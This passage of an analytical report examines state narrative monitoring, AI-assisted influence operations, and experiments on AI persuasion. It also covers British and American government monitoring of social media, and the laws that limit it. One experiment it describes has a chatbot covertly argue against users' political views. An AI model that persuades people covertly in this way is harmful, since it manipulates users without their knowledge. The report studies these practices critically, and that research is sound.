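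The same cluster asked for risk assessments of protests and petitioning, and for a concept for a monitoring system. The system would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", store logs, download videos for analysis and send warnings. ChatGPT gave general advice on storing and managing data but none on how to collect it for surveillance. OpenAI couldn't establish which institution the users worked for. It is also unclear whether the same person worked on both the monitoring and the propaganda, or whether the monitoring system would have guided the propaganda.

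A commercial product can also combine analysis with influence operations. The S2T pilot that profiled users in the Gulf, for example, had prepared more than 255 fake accounts.

### What companies promise their clients

In China, vendors commonly sell both monitoring and systems for managing online commentators. Ohlberg describes "Army Dog", a system from the monitoring company Zhongke Dianji that lets administrators assign tasks to commentators, hand out talking points and decide when and where comments appear. Beijing TRS, a publicly traded company that names the Ministry of State Security as a customer, also sells both. It isn't clear whether the ministry uses the commentator system.

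GoLaxy publicly sells sentiment analysis. In internal documents described in a New York Times report, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, the company claims that its "Smart Propaganda System", or GoPro, can also reshape public opinion for the Chinese government and target individual users. According to Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025), the files include profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress. Axios couldn't verify the documents, and GoLaxy denied the claims. Two Vanderbilt University researchers, Goldstein and Benson, have since made the files public in *The GoLaxy Documents*.

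GoLaxy may not have achieved much of this yet. Ohlberg notes that researchers found the company's fake accounts at an early stage of development, and that fully autonomous systems still seem to be mostly in testing.

The Social Design Agency's accounts of its own success also warrant caution. One of its targets was for the far-right party Alternative for Germany to reach 20% in the polls. After the 2024 European elections, it counted the right's gains as a "serious success" for its social media campaign. But poll numbers and election results change for many reasons, and the agency had no way of knowing what would have happened without its work.

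*Beyond Operation Doppelgänger* (Pamment and Tsurtsumia, 2025) examines more than 3,000 leaked documents about the agency's best-known campaign, which imitated the websites of established newspapers. It concludes that people had overestimated the campaign's impact. It also finds that the agency exploited Western countermeasures to strengthen its own position, which suggests that exposing a campaign does not always weaken it.

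The same questions apply to Western military programmes. DARPA's 2011 programme required its counter-messages to be truthful, which distinguishes it from an agency that keeps a "Register of Fakes and Doppelgangers". But the sponsor of a truthful message can still hide its identity, and a list of research goals is no better evidence than a Chinese sales brochure of how the technology was later used.

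### How far did these operations spread?

Anthropic and OpenAI both rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far a campaign spreads beyond the accounts that started it. A Category One campaign stays on one platform and doesn't spread. Category Two includes campaigns on several platforms that never reach real communities. A Category Three campaign reaches multiple communities on multiple platforms, and a Category Four campaign gets into mainstream media. In Category Five, celebrities amplify the campaign, and in Category Six, it has consequences such as a change in policy or calls for violence.

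| Operation | Category | What investigators found |
|---|---|---|
| Tech and Tariffs | One | Little or no engagement with most posts |
| Malaysian platform | Two | No evidence of spread into real communities |
| MEK-aligned operation | Two | Spread through its own outlets, with real engagement unknown |
| Emirati-linked operation | Three | Activity on several platforms, with no confirmed effect on policy |
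| Cyber special operations | Not rated | Most anti-Takaichi posts had no real engagement |

The ratings aren't strictly comparable. Anthropic also rated a fake-news operation in Bangladesh Category Three because matching videos appeared on several platforms, although it found no evidence that they reached a wider audience. OpenAI's description of Category Three seems to require more than matching posts on several platforms.

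The campaign against Takaichi drew very few recorded views. By late November 2025, none of the YouTube videos that OpenAI checked had more than four views, and the most popular meme on the art site Pixiv had 108. Even if every viewer had changed their mind, the effect on a national election would have been too small to notice. The platforms may have removed more successful posts before investigators could find them, since the user's own report said that the campaign lost almost 200 accounts in its first few days. But even the user, who had every reason to make the work look good, reported that of the unit's more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, fewer than 150 (less than 0.3%) got over 300 shares or comments.

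A few operations do reach large audiences. In June 2025 a fake news video claimed that President Zelensky had bought his mother an apartment in Dubai's Burj Khalifa. RFE/RL's *Kremlin-Backed Disinformation Unit Tied To Zelenskyy Dubai Apartment Hoax* links the story to the Social Design Agency. A former British parliamentary candidate's post about it got about 2 million views, and another post got about 1.5 million. The agency's internal estimate of 86 million possible views is unverified.

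The agency also bought advertisements on Meta's platforms. CheckFirst's *Influence by Design* (2025) estimates that they got more than 123,000 clicks in the European Union after the EU had sanctioned the agency, and earned Meta at least $338,000. That is about $2.75 per click, a high price given that a reader may close the page at once.

A campaign can also become news by doing something offline. In September 2025 a group left pigs' heads marked "Macron" outside nine mosques and cultural centres in and around Paris. A Serbian court later convicted three men and found that Russian intelligence had directed them. Laine and colleagues obtained an internal report on the operation, which ends with a long list of real news articles about the attack. Whoever wrote it had evidently used media monitoring to measure the operation's success.

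### How persuasive is AI?

The Breakout Scale measures spread, but a message can spread widely without changing anyone's mind. The best recent evidence on persuasion comes from experiments, and their results differ greatly depending on whether people have agreed to a conversation.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something non-political. The AI moved opinions further than every group of human persuaders, beating elite debaters by 4.6 points and professional canvassers by 5.9.

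The fourth experiment measured behaviour. After a conversation about Save the Children, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. The AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence compared with the control group, and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

The AI's main advantage was probably the amount of information it could deliver. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, that fell to about 12, and the AI did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, which helps propagandists. But the AI's effect faded, dropping from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later.

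*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two other survey experiments in which leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. But experimenters can pay people to take part in a political conversation, while a propagandist usually has to find people who will do so without pay.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion hidden in everyday chatbot use. They built a chatbot, had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks, and then randomly divided them into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each participant's existing view on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them had a single,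 openly persuasive conversation at the end.

| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Change in support in a hypothetical vote | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The covert effect on the hypothetical vote was too small to distinguish from zero. Many participants never encountered the message. The researchers had chosen a subject that touches on jobs and money, and they later added economic news and conversation prompts to bring it up more often, but 40% of the covert group still never saw basic income mentioned.

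Neither experiment closely matches a network of fake accounts. The covert chatbot was a trusted assistant with a captive audience, while a stranger's post on X gets a few seconds of attention. The conversations in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues are closer to the MEK-aligned operation, where an AI talked to people one at a time while posing as somebody they knew. That operation might therefore have been more persuasive per person than its low Breakout rating suggests, although nobody has measured its effect.

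### What does better targeting add?

Better targeting can help a campaign reach more suitable people or tailor its message to each person. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, the covert chatbot wasn't persuasive even though it already had each participant's view on basic income, which a propagandist would normally have to infer. If the chatbot affected only the 60% who saw a mention, the effect on them was about 0.034 ÷ 0.6, or 0.057 standard deviations, which is still only about a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. So low exposure explains only part of the gap, and the rest is probably because a passing remark is less persuasive than a whole conversation.

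The evidence on tailoring messages to individuals is mixed. Velez and colleagues cite an experiment by Tappin and colleagues in which randomly chosen messages and optimised messages both shifted opinion on basic income. On an immigration policy, only microtargeting (matching the message to the recipient's characteristics) produced a clear shift. Profiling may therefore be more useful on subjects where people already have firm views.

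Choosing who spreads the message could matter more than tailoring it. OpenAI describes a Russian-linked user who had ChatGPT write seven tweets from one prompt, six of which appeared on different X accounts. The most-viewed tweet came from an account with over 600,000 followers and got more than 150,000 views, while the least-viewed came from an account with 827 followers and got 57. Six tweets are weak evidence, but they suggest that a map of influential accounts would be more useful to a propagandist than a psychological profile of each reader. The Social Design Agency's plan to monitor 10,000 accounts for influence among opinion leaders is consistent with this, as is the Burj Khalifa hoax, which spread through people who already had large audiences.

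A direct test would give narrative analysis software to some campaign planners and not to others, then compare how many people each group reached and persuaded. None of these experiments made that comparison. Even that test would miss part of the harm, because a dossier on a journalist or an exile can help someone intimidate them without persuading anyone.

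## What happened when democratic governments monitored narratives at home?

British and American agencies that searched the internet for disinformation, security threats or support for terrorism also collected lawful criticism of their own governments. American officials even revoked visas over what people had posted. In both countries, the targets changed after a new party took power. It is less clear how much of this work software did, because the best-documented cases involve officials and contractors reading posts.

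### Britain's Counter Disinformation Unit

The British government formed a disinformation policy team in March 2018, after the Salisbury poisonings, and turned it into the Counter Disinformation Unit a year later. These dates come from *National Security Online Information Team*, an entry in the partisan wiki Powerbase that cites a civil servant's evidence to the Covid inquiry. The unit monitored the 2019 elections, then began work on COVID-19 in March 2020.

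Much of what is known about the British government's monitoring during the pandemic comes from Big Brother Watch's *Inside Whitehall's Ministry of Truth* (2023). The civil liberties group made scores of freedom of information requests, and dozens of public figures asked the government for the data it held on them. Some of the files came from the Counter Disinformation Unit, then in the culture department, and others came from the Rapid Response Unit in the Cabinet Office.

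| Person | What they had said | Who recorded it |
|---|---|---|
| David Davis, Conservative MP | Vaccine passports were discriminatory | Rapid Response Unit |
| Chris Green, Conservative MP, and Andy Burnham, Labour mayor | Opposed local lockdowns | Rapid Response Unit |
| Carl Heneghan, professor | Asked whether the "rule of six" limit on gatherings was arbitrary | Rapid Response Unit |
| Alexandre de Figueiredo, vaccine confidence researcher | Mass vaccination of children had risks, including to confidence in vaccines | A contractor, for the Counter Disinformation Unit |

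The files also included comments by Keir Starmer, then leader of the Labour opposition, and by journalists such as Peter Hitchens and Julia Hartley-Brewer. According to the Law Gazette, the units had flagged posts by Lord Sumption, a former Supreme Court judge.

The army's 77th Brigade, which specialises in information warfare, also took part. Early in the pandemic, it collected British citizens' tweets about COVID-19 and passed them to the Cabinet Office. It also analysed public sentiment about the government's response. Senior generals had denied that troops spied on the British public, but a whistleblower from the brigade told Big Brother Watch that they did.

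Some of this monitoring resembles ordinary press work. Ministers need to know that an MP opposes vaccine passports, and press cuttings could have told them. But the Rapid Response Unit put Davis in a "vaccine hesitancy" report, although his argument was about discrimination. A reader could easily have mistaken his political objection to a policy for a rumour about vaccines.

### Did the unit track narratives or people?

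Parallel Parliament reproduces the government's reply to the Big Brother Watch report. The government said the unit monitors narratives and trends but "does not monitor individuals". It said names and social media handles might appear incidentally in the posts the unit reviewed, and that the unit took no action on content from journalists or politicians.

The released files only partly contradict this. Three of the four rows in the table concern the Rapid Response Unit, which the reply didn't cover. None of the published examples shows the Counter Disinformation Unit following one person over time.

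The de Figueiredo case is harder to reconcile with the reply. A contractor picked out a post by a named academic and sent it to the unit. The promise to leave journalists and politicians alone didn't protect him. He was arguing about how to maintain public confidence in vaccines, his field of research.

The government's description of its searches could still be accurate. An analyst who searches for "vaccine passports" will find critics of them without looking for anyone in particular. If the analyst then copies the critics' names into a report, officials receive information about individuals from a search for a narrative. The report's contents are what matter to the people named, but the government's reply mostly described how the unit searched.

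The files can't show how often this happened. Many became public because people requested data about themselves, and such requests can only return records that mention the requester. The unit may have written many more reports that named nobody.

Contractors searched Twitter for posts that seemed to break its rules and passed them to the unit, which could refer them to the platform. Big Brother Watch's summary doesn't claim that platforms removed any of the posts in the table. Even so, Gavin Millar KC, a barrister who wrote a legal commentary for the group's report, thought many of the interferences with free expression were probably unlawful. He told the Law Gazette that "suppressing disagreement with government policy is not a lawful aim".

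### What did the data protection regulator check?

Powerbase lists a report on the unit by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator. The only document the ICO has released on the outcome is a short letter closing the case.

The ICO looked into the unit after the Telegraph reported in June 2023 that it monitored individuals' social media posts. Eight weeks later, the ICO told the science department, which had taken over the unit, that it would not pursue the matter (ICO, 2023). The ICO's letter summarises the department's explanation that the unit anonymised personal data "wherever possible" and typically kept it for no more than two years. The letter also notes that the unit had a privacy notice, a data protection impact assessment and a contract with the company that helped it analyse social media.

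The regulator could have done all of this without reading the unit's reports, and the letter doesn't mention that anyone read them. When a member of the public later asked for any report or guidance on the unit, ICO (2024) replied that the letter was all it held. It had treated the matter as an "incident", a preliminary assessment of whether a full investigation is necessary, and never opened one. The closure is therefore weak evidence that the unit followed the rules, and it doesn't settle whether the unit should have collected criticism of the government.

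### A new name and a 95% claim

In October 2023 the government renamed the unit the National Security Online Information Team, or NSOIT. The team's remit is wider than the focus on foreign threats that its new name suggests. The science department's privacy notice, *National Security Online Information Team* (DSIT, 2024), says that the team responds to misinformation, which is merely incorrect or misleading, as well as to deliberate disinformation. In March 2025 a minister said that the team "does not actively collect personal data" but may receive and process some (Parallel Parliament, *National Security Online Information Team*, 2025).

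Big Brother Watch's *Government’s secret counter-disinformation policies revealed* (2024) describes some real limits in the team's internal policy. Analysts may look only at public posts. They must search for content rather than for people, and may not repeatedly target the same person, although that person may keep appearing in their results. Ministers must approve sustained monitoring of a narrative, as they did for COVID-19 and Russia's war in Ukraine.

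The policy also calls for the team to keep less personal data in its records. This protects privacy but makes the team harder to hold to account, because people are less likely to find out that analysts collected their posts. Big Brother Watch's lawyers advised that a legal challenge would have little or no chance unless someone was known to have been affected.

The group also said that government flags to social media platforms had "plummeted by 95%" since it published its investigation. It gave no source, comparison dates or counts, so the drop could have been from 20 flags to one or from 2,000 to 100.

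Even if the figure is right, the campaign may not have caused the fall in flags. The unit was probably busiest during the pandemic, so flags would have fallen anyway if the comparison starts then. The figure also leaves out monitoring that never led to a flag, as in most of the cases in the table.

The team was in the news again after it monitored social media during the riots of August 2024, under a Labour government. Big Brother Watch's *Conservative politicians demand investigation into Government spy unit* (2025) reports that Julia Lopez, the Conservative shadow technology secretary, called for an investigation into the team's monitoring of speech critical of the police and government policies. The team had collected posts by critics of lockdown under a Conservative government, and its files had included comments by Starmer, who was now the prime minister responsible for it.

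### The US Postal Service searches for protests

In April 2021, Yahoo News revealed that analysts at the US Postal Service's law enforcement arm were searching social media for posts about planned protests as part of the Internet Covert Operations Program. One bulletin they shared with other agencies described posts by right-wing users on Parler and Telegram about demonstrations planned for 20 March. Yahoo News later reported that the analysts ran keyword searches with software from Zignal Labs, a narrative-tracking company.

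In March 2022 the Postal Service's inspector general found that some of the searches had exceeded the service's legal authority, because the keywords had no connection to the mail. The service's law enforcement arm disagreed with this finding. It had already renamed the programme the Analytics Team.

More accurate software wouldn't have fixed this, because the problem was what the analysts searched for.

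### ICE buys a narrative tracker

Zignal's product is a narrative tool that moved into policing. The company started in Silicon Valley in 2011 and sold software that helped public relations firms and political campaigns spot and respond to narrative trends. In 2021 it announced a new focus on defence and intelligence. Truthout's *ICE Just Spent Millions on a Social Media Surveillance AI Program*, a republished investigation by The Lever, reports that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) obtained licences for the software in September 2025 through a five-year, $5.7 million contract with a reseller.

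ICE's intelligence unit will use Zignal for "real-time data analysis for criminal investigations", according to the procurement notice. The software analyses more than 8 billion posts a day, according to a company brochure. Civil liberties lawyers fear that the agency will use it to scrutinise immigrants' political speech. ICE's interest in social media makes that fear reasonable, but neither document shows which searches the agency has run, and the licence isn't evidence that it has scrutinised such speech.

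The United Auto Workers and two other unions are suing the government over its social media monitoring, but they also haven't established whether ICE has used Zignal to look for disfavoured views. UAW's *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026) lists the Zignal contract among many others and alleges only that the government uses "these or other similar" technologies for that purpose.

Some other products on the list seem better suited to watching individuals. According to the complaint, which relies on procurement records, press reports and marketing material, ICE has bought Tangles, which can analyse the sentiment of a target's posts and add accounts to a watch list. It has also bought ONYX, whose maker says it can track changes in a person's emotions and estimate how much of a "risk" they pose. An agency with these tools wouldn't need to adapt narrative-tracking software to monitor individuals.

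ICE still seems to need human analysts. In October 2025 it issued a request for information asking companies how they would staff two new teams to search social media and build dossiers, and how they would use AI to help. The request shows what the agency wanted rather than what it had.

*We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia* (Ball, 2026) describes a much more extreme scenario, in which the FBI uses hundreds of AI personas to infiltrate protest groups and then identifies the members. Ball says that this is hypothetical, although the technology for it exists. His most useful point is that American agencies can legally buy commercial data that ties an anonymous account to a name, for instance because its owner once used it to log in to a delivery service. The agencies may therefore be able to name a critic without asking the platform.

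### Reviewing visa holders' posts

The State Department's "Catch and Revoke" programme showed the clearest link between monitoring and punishment. Axios reported in March 2025, citing senior officials, that the programme included "AI-assisted reviews" of tens of thousands of student visa holders' social media accounts. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that month that he wouldn't discuss how the government identified people because it was "looking for more", and officials have said little about the technology since.

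More is known about the human analysts' work. Officials testified about it in July 2025 in a separate case, *AAUP v. Rubio*, and the unions' complaint draws heavily on their testimony. The Department of Homeland Security set up a "Tiger Team" of intelligence analysts. The team's leaders initially gave them thousands of names. The analysts looked through those people's posts and other public information, and sent reports on some of them to the State Department. One report concluded that Badar Khan Suri, a researcher at Georgetown University, "appears to post pro-Palestinian content". The State Department revoked his visa, and immigration agents arrested him outside his home.

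This is nearly the opposite of narrative analysis, because the analysts started with names and looked for opinions instead of starting with a story. The best-documented cases therefore don't show that AI found anyone. AI may have helped produce the list of names or review other accounts, but the testimony the unions cite doesn't establish this.

Better analysis might not have protected the targets. A senior State Department official worried that Rümeysa Öztürk, a graduate student, might be punished even though there was no evidence that she was antisemitic or supported a terrorist organisation. The department revoked her visa anyway. Immigration judges later ended the deportation cases against her and Mohsen Mahdawi, a student at Columbia University, because the government had not met its burden of proof.

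The government has sometimes made its reasons public. On 14 October 2025 it revoked six people's visas over comments about the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, and the State Department posted examples of what they had written. In the Chinese and Iranian cases, investigators struggled to connect specific posts to specific punishments, but here the department announced the connection itself.

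Officials say these decisions protect national security. A State Department spokesman said the people affected had put Americans' safety at risk and committed acts of "anti-American, pro-terrorist, and antisemitic hate". A government can reasonably refuse a visa to someone who recruits for a terrorist group. But John Armstrong, a senior official in the visa bureau, testified that support for terrorism could include calling Israel an "apartheid state" or asking the United States to limit military aid to it. A classifier using that definition would flag a lot of ordinary political argument.

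Officials would probably want automation because they have so many people to vet. The government says all 55 million visa holders are subject to "continuous vetting". The immigration agency USCIS, which handles green cards and citizenship, reported only 12,502 social media checks for "anti-American ideologies" in the 2025 fiscal year. In February 2026 the administration approved a plan for USCIS to collect social media handles from about 3.5 million people a year, roughly 280 times that number. USCIS could check only a small sample of these accounts by hand without far more staff.

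| Programme | What documents or testimony show | What critics fear | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postal Service | Analysts searched for posts about protests | Routine police monitoring of protest | Searches in 2021, some beyond the service's authority |
| ICE and Zignal | A five-year licence for $5.7 million | Tracking immigrants' political speech | No particular search is publicly documented |
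| State Department visa reviews | Analysts reported on named people, and officials revoked visas over speech | AI screening of every visa holder | Human reviews are well documented, but AI's role is not |

### Where do the lawsuits stand?

The unions' case has survived its first major test, but the court hasn't yet decided whether the monitoring is lawful. The unions sued in October 2025, arguing that the programme violated the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. The government replied that they lacked standing, the right to bring the case, as Law360's *International Union, United Automobile, Aerospace and Agricultural Implement Workers of America* reports.

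On 1 October 2026 Judge Alvin Hellerstein found that the unions had standing and refused to dismiss the case, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *International Union, United Automobile, Aerospace and Agricultural Implement Workers of America*. He ordered the government to file its answer by 16 October. In *Our Lawsuit Against the Trump Administration’s Social Media Surveillance Moves Forward*, Femia (2026), a lawyer for the unions at the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, calls the ruling a win for free speech. The docket, last updated in mid-November, shows no order to stop the monitoring. If the case proceeds to an exchange of evidence, that evidence may reveal which tools the agencies used and on whom.

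Courts have ruled differently in the other cases. In *AAUP v. Rubio*, a federal judge in Massachusetts ruled in September 2025 that officials had violated the First Amendment by targeting noncitizens for pro-Palestinian speech. But Inside Higher Ed reports that another judge threw out a lawsuit over a rule that makes student visa applicants unlock their social media accounts for review. People outside the country generally have weaker constitutional claims than people living in it, so the unions have focused on noncitizens who are lawfully in the United States.

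### Did people stop speaking?

Two of the unions in the case, the Communications Workers of America and the American Federation of Teachers, surveyed the people they represent about the monitoring. About a third of those who had heard of it said it had changed how they used social media.

| | CWA | AFT |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 223 | 1,655 |
| Had heard of the monitoring | 126 | 1,008 |
| Changed their social media use because of it | 41 | 332 |
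| Noncitizens who changed it | 4 of 9 | 43 of 54 |
| Held back from posting at least once | 33 | 274 |

The noncitizens' answers are striking but come from very small groups. All nine AFT respondents with temporary-worker (H) visas said they had changed their behaviour, as did 22 of 30 permanent residents, whose status is more secure. Most of the AFT respondents who changed their behaviour didn't identify as noncitizens, and some people feared for relatives, colleagues or classmates rather than themselves.

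We can't determine from these surveys how common self-censorship is. Fewer than one in a thousand of the AFT's 1.8 million members responded, and frightened people had more reason to do so. The unions also gathered the answers for a lawsuit in which evidence of harm helps their case. About a third of the respondents who had heard of the monitoring reported changing their behaviour because of it, which is about a fifth of all respondents if nobody who was unaware of it did so.

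The surveys also can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of arrests and threats. One graduate worker deleted posts about Palestine and gender identity before a trip abroad in March 2025, mainly because the government had detained Mahmoud Khalil, a protest leader at Columbia University, and other students. Another deleted posts from a private account that didn't carry their real name after reading news about the AI reviews. The arrests probably made the monitoring much more frightening, because they showed that a post could have consequences.

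A before-and-after comparison avoids some of these problems. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney tracked views of 48 terrorism-related Wikipedia articles over 32 months. Views dropped abruptly after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American internet surveillance. The study didn't rely on people's accounts of their own behaviour, but it measured reading rather than posting, and other events could have affected interest in terrorism. Nobody seems to have published a comparable study of the visa reviews.

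Fear of monitoring can also lead genuine users to hide their online activity, which can look suspicious and could attract more monitoring. Across the two surveys, 53 people said they had changed accounts to separate them from their real identity, and 105 said they had deleted accounts. A detector that looks for anonymous or recently created profiles might flag some of these people. The State Department told officers handling applications from people travelling to Harvard to consider whether having a private account or no online presence was a sign of "evasiveness".

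### When counter-disinformation became the target

American conservatives had argued for years that counter-disinformation work was a form of censorship. Their main example was the Election Integrity Partnership, in which researchers from Stanford, the University of Washington and other organisations looked for false claims about the 2020 election and reported some to platforms. America First Legal, a conservative legal group, sued people and organisations behind the partnership and a related project on vaccines, alleging that they conspired with the federal government to target conservative speech about elections and COVID-19.

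The researchers replied that they had studied public posts and that platforms made their own decisions. Their 2021 report, *The Long Fuse*, found that platforms had labelled, removed or restricted 35% of the links that the partnership sent them. Platforms took no action on most of the links, which suggests that they decided for themselves, but a referral from a respected university may still have influenced their decisions to act on the rest.

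The complaint has some merit even if there was no conspiracy. A group that looks for false stories about an election will flag more posts from whichever side is spreading more of them at the time, so its work can have a political effect even if it is right about every post. That is a good reason for researchers to publish what they flag and why, but a political effect doesn't make it censorship to tell a platform that a post is false.

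In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court considered claims that federal officials had pressured platforms into suppressing posts. It decided that the plaintiffs lacked standing because they hadn't shown that the officials' actions caused the restrictions they complained about, so it never ruled on whether the government's contacts with platforms amounted to censorship.

By then, much of the work had stopped. America First Legal says the Stanford Internet Observatory, which had helped to lead the partnership, shut down in June 2024 amid the group's lawsuit and a congressional investigation. It also says the partnership did not operate during the 2024 election. Stanford denied that it was dismantling the observatory, but the observatory's leading researchers on election rumours had left. Legal and political pressure can weaken this kind of research even when no court has found that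 the researchers did anything wrong.

The next administration then made such work a reason to refuse a visa. *Judge halts visa denials tied to social media work* (2026) reports that Rubio announced a policy in May 2025 under which consular officers screened applicants' CVs and public profiles for work in content moderation, fact-checking or misinformation research. Officials said the policy defended Americans' free speech against foreign censors, but it also covered "trust and safety" work, which includes protecting users from fraud and child abuse.

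The same politicians could therefore oppose one kind of monitoring and support another. Stephen Miller founded America First Legal, which accused researchers of helping the government to suppress speech. As a senior White House official in 2025, he and his deputy held at least a dozen meetings with other agencies about revoking student visas, according to testimony that the unions cite. Foreigners who criticise the government from inside the United States are taking part in the same public debate as Americans, though there may be a real legal difference between them. Miller might argue that the First Amendment protects Americans' posts but gives foreigners no right to a visa.

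The targets of US monitoring changed almost completely in four years. In 2021 postal analysts were reading right-wing accounts on Parler and Telegram. By 2025 the government was reviewing pro-Palestinian students' posts and looking for misinformation researchers among visa applicants. Career officials explain some of the continuity between administrations, since the postal programme began in 2018, during Trump's first term. But elected leaders could direct agencies to new targets without new technology.

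EIG Law's *Federal Court Temporarily Blocks Visa Restrictions Targeting Social Media Researchers* reports that Chief Judge James Boasberg suspended the visa policy on 14 July 2026 while a lawsuit by the Coalition for Independent Technology Research proceeds. He found that the policy unconstitutionally discriminated against a viewpoint. Conservatives had accused the researchers of helping the government do something similar.

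## Which laws limit this monitoring, and where do they stop?

European and American laws restrict particular steps in automated narrative analysis, such as keeping files on named people, unmasking pseudonyms and profiling suspects with AI, but none bans the analysis outright. These limits are weakest when the text is already public, the user is an intelligence service or the buyer is a foreign government.

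### Does a public post keep any privacy protection?

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds Britain and every EU country, protects private life. In *Rotaru v. Romania* (2000), a case about a secret service file on a man's political activities, the European Court of Human Rights held that Article 8 can cover even public information if the authorities systematically collect and store it.

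The same court ruled in 2019 on the case of John Catt, a British campaigner with no convictions. Catt had asked the police for his data and learned that he was on an "extremism database". Britain's Supreme Court ruled that the police had kept the information lawfully, but the Strasbourg court overturned that decision, as The Justice Gap reports. It found that the authorities hadn't shown why they still needed his data. The police unit held details of 9,000 campaigners, some of them taken from websites, according to Privacy International's *Social media monitoring in the UK*.

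Six weeks later, the Court of Appeal in England reached a very different result in *Butt v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2019), a case about statements made online and in public. Salman Butt edits Islam21C, a website about Islamic beliefs. A Home Office unit had identified him as a "hate speaker", relying on a think tank project's digest of campus events. The court held that Article 8 didn't apply, because Butt couldn't reasonably expect privacy in statements he had deliberately made public. It also found that the unit hadn't collected information about him systematically, and that the collection was justified even if Article 8 did apply.

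A narrative tool collects information systematically, so it isn't obvious which case it resembles. The Court of Appeal held that a person needs a reasonable expectation of privacy even when information is collected systematically, which is hard to reconcile with *Rotaru*. Butt took his case to the European Court of Human Rights, where it was still pending in 2024.

Privacy International, a London campaign group, intervened on the privacy side. In *Salman Butt v the United Kingdom*, the group argues that security agencies use public posts in ways that go beyond what their writers expect. Its *Global Report on the Authoritarian use of Technology* (October 2026) classes social media intelligence with spyware, facial recognition, phone extraction and mass interception as technologies that help states control whole populations. The group also argues that people often have no way to challenge the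 use of these technologies.

The opposing view is that reading what someone has published isn't a search. A police officer may read a newspaper or listen to a speaker in a park, and it would be odd if the same words became private because the officer read them on a screen. It would also be dangerous if police needed permission to read a threat posted openly.

This seems right for a single post but much less convincing for ten years of posts, which software can easily combine into a political history that no single post contains. Grouping social media monitoring with spyware still overstates the case, because spyware takes messages that the owner never published.

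British surveillance law doesn't deal well with this difference. The Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 requires authorisation for covert surveillance that is likely to obtain private information, but the Court of Appeal found no surveillance in Butt's case. Official guidance accepts that repeatedly viewing an open profile might count as surveillance. The Department for Work and Pensions thinks the law may apply if staff view someone's posts more than twice, while Blaenau Gwent council told Privacy International that browsing a suspect's open Facebook page isn't covert. Counting visits makes little sense for software, which can copy an entire profile in one visit.

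The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits organisations from processing data that reveal political opinions. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that the rules on such sensitive data also cover facts that someone could infer from other data, which matters for software that guesses people's views.

The GDPR makes an exception for data that a person has "manifestly made public", but the EU's Court of Justice reads it narrowly. In a 2023 case about Meta, it held that clicking a "like" button counts only if the user has knowingly chosen to show that activity to an unlimited number of people. In 2024 it held that a man's mention of his sexual orientation at a public event didn't permit the use of other data about it. By the same reasoning, a resident who complains about the price of petrol has made that complaint public, but probably not the political leaning that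 software infers from her other activity.

An organisation also needs a legal basis under the GDPR for using public data. Platforms can usually rely on their contracts with users when they look for coordinated accounts, as Lahmann notes in Verfassungsblog, but a state has no such contract with its citizens. A government team therefore needs a law that assigns it the task. Police investigating crimes follow a separate EU directive, which allows them to process data about political opinions only when strictly necessary. Neither the GDPR nor the directive covers national security.

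American law gives public posts much less protection. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, but the Supreme Court held in *Katz v. United States* (1967) that it doesn't protect what a person "knowingly exposes to the public". The best argument for limiting bulk collection comes from *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), in which the Court required a warrant for a week of phone location records, partly because they reveal so much about a person's life. But phones generate those records automatically, while people choose to post, so courts could easily reject the comparison.

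The First Amendment doesn't clearly fill the gap. *Laird v. Tatum* (1972) concerned a forerunner of modern monitoring, an Army programme that gathered information on civilian political activity, mainly from the news media and other published sources, and stored some of it on computers. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the programme's targets couldn't sue merely because they felt deterred from speaking. The unions suing over the monitoring of visa holders' posts have so far overcome this obstacle, partly because people have lost visas over what they wrote.

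European law protects the identity behind a pseudonym more firmly than what is posted under it. In *Benedik v. Slovenia* (2018), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation of Article 8 because police had obtained the name behind an IP address without a court order. American investigators can often get basic subscriber details from a provider with a subpoena, which doesn't require a judge's prior approval.

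### May a state keep records of lawful speech?

The US Privacy Act of 1974 has the most direct rule. A federal agency may not keep a record "describing how any individual exercises rights guaranteed by the First Amendment" unless a statute expressly authorises the record, the person agrees to it, or it is relevant to an authorised law enforcement activity. Agencies can exempt their investigative files from many parts of the Act, but not from this rule.

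The rule applies to records about identifiable people, so an agency can count posts critical of the government as long as it doesn't record who wrote them. The Act was meant to prevent reports that rank critics by name, unless the law enforcement exception applies.

That exception is broad, and whether it lets an agency keep a file could depend on which court hears the case. In 1996, the federal appeals court in Washington held that an agency needs a valid law enforcement purpose only when it collects the information. In *Garris v. FBI* (2019), the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, held that the agency also needs one to keep it. The court ordered the FBI to delete a 2004 memo about an editor of the news site Antiwar.com.

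The Act also protects only citizens and permanent residents. It covers Mohsen Mahdawi, who had a green card, but not Rümeysa Öztürk, who was on a student visa. It therefore excludes most of the people whose posts the State Department's programme was designed to review.

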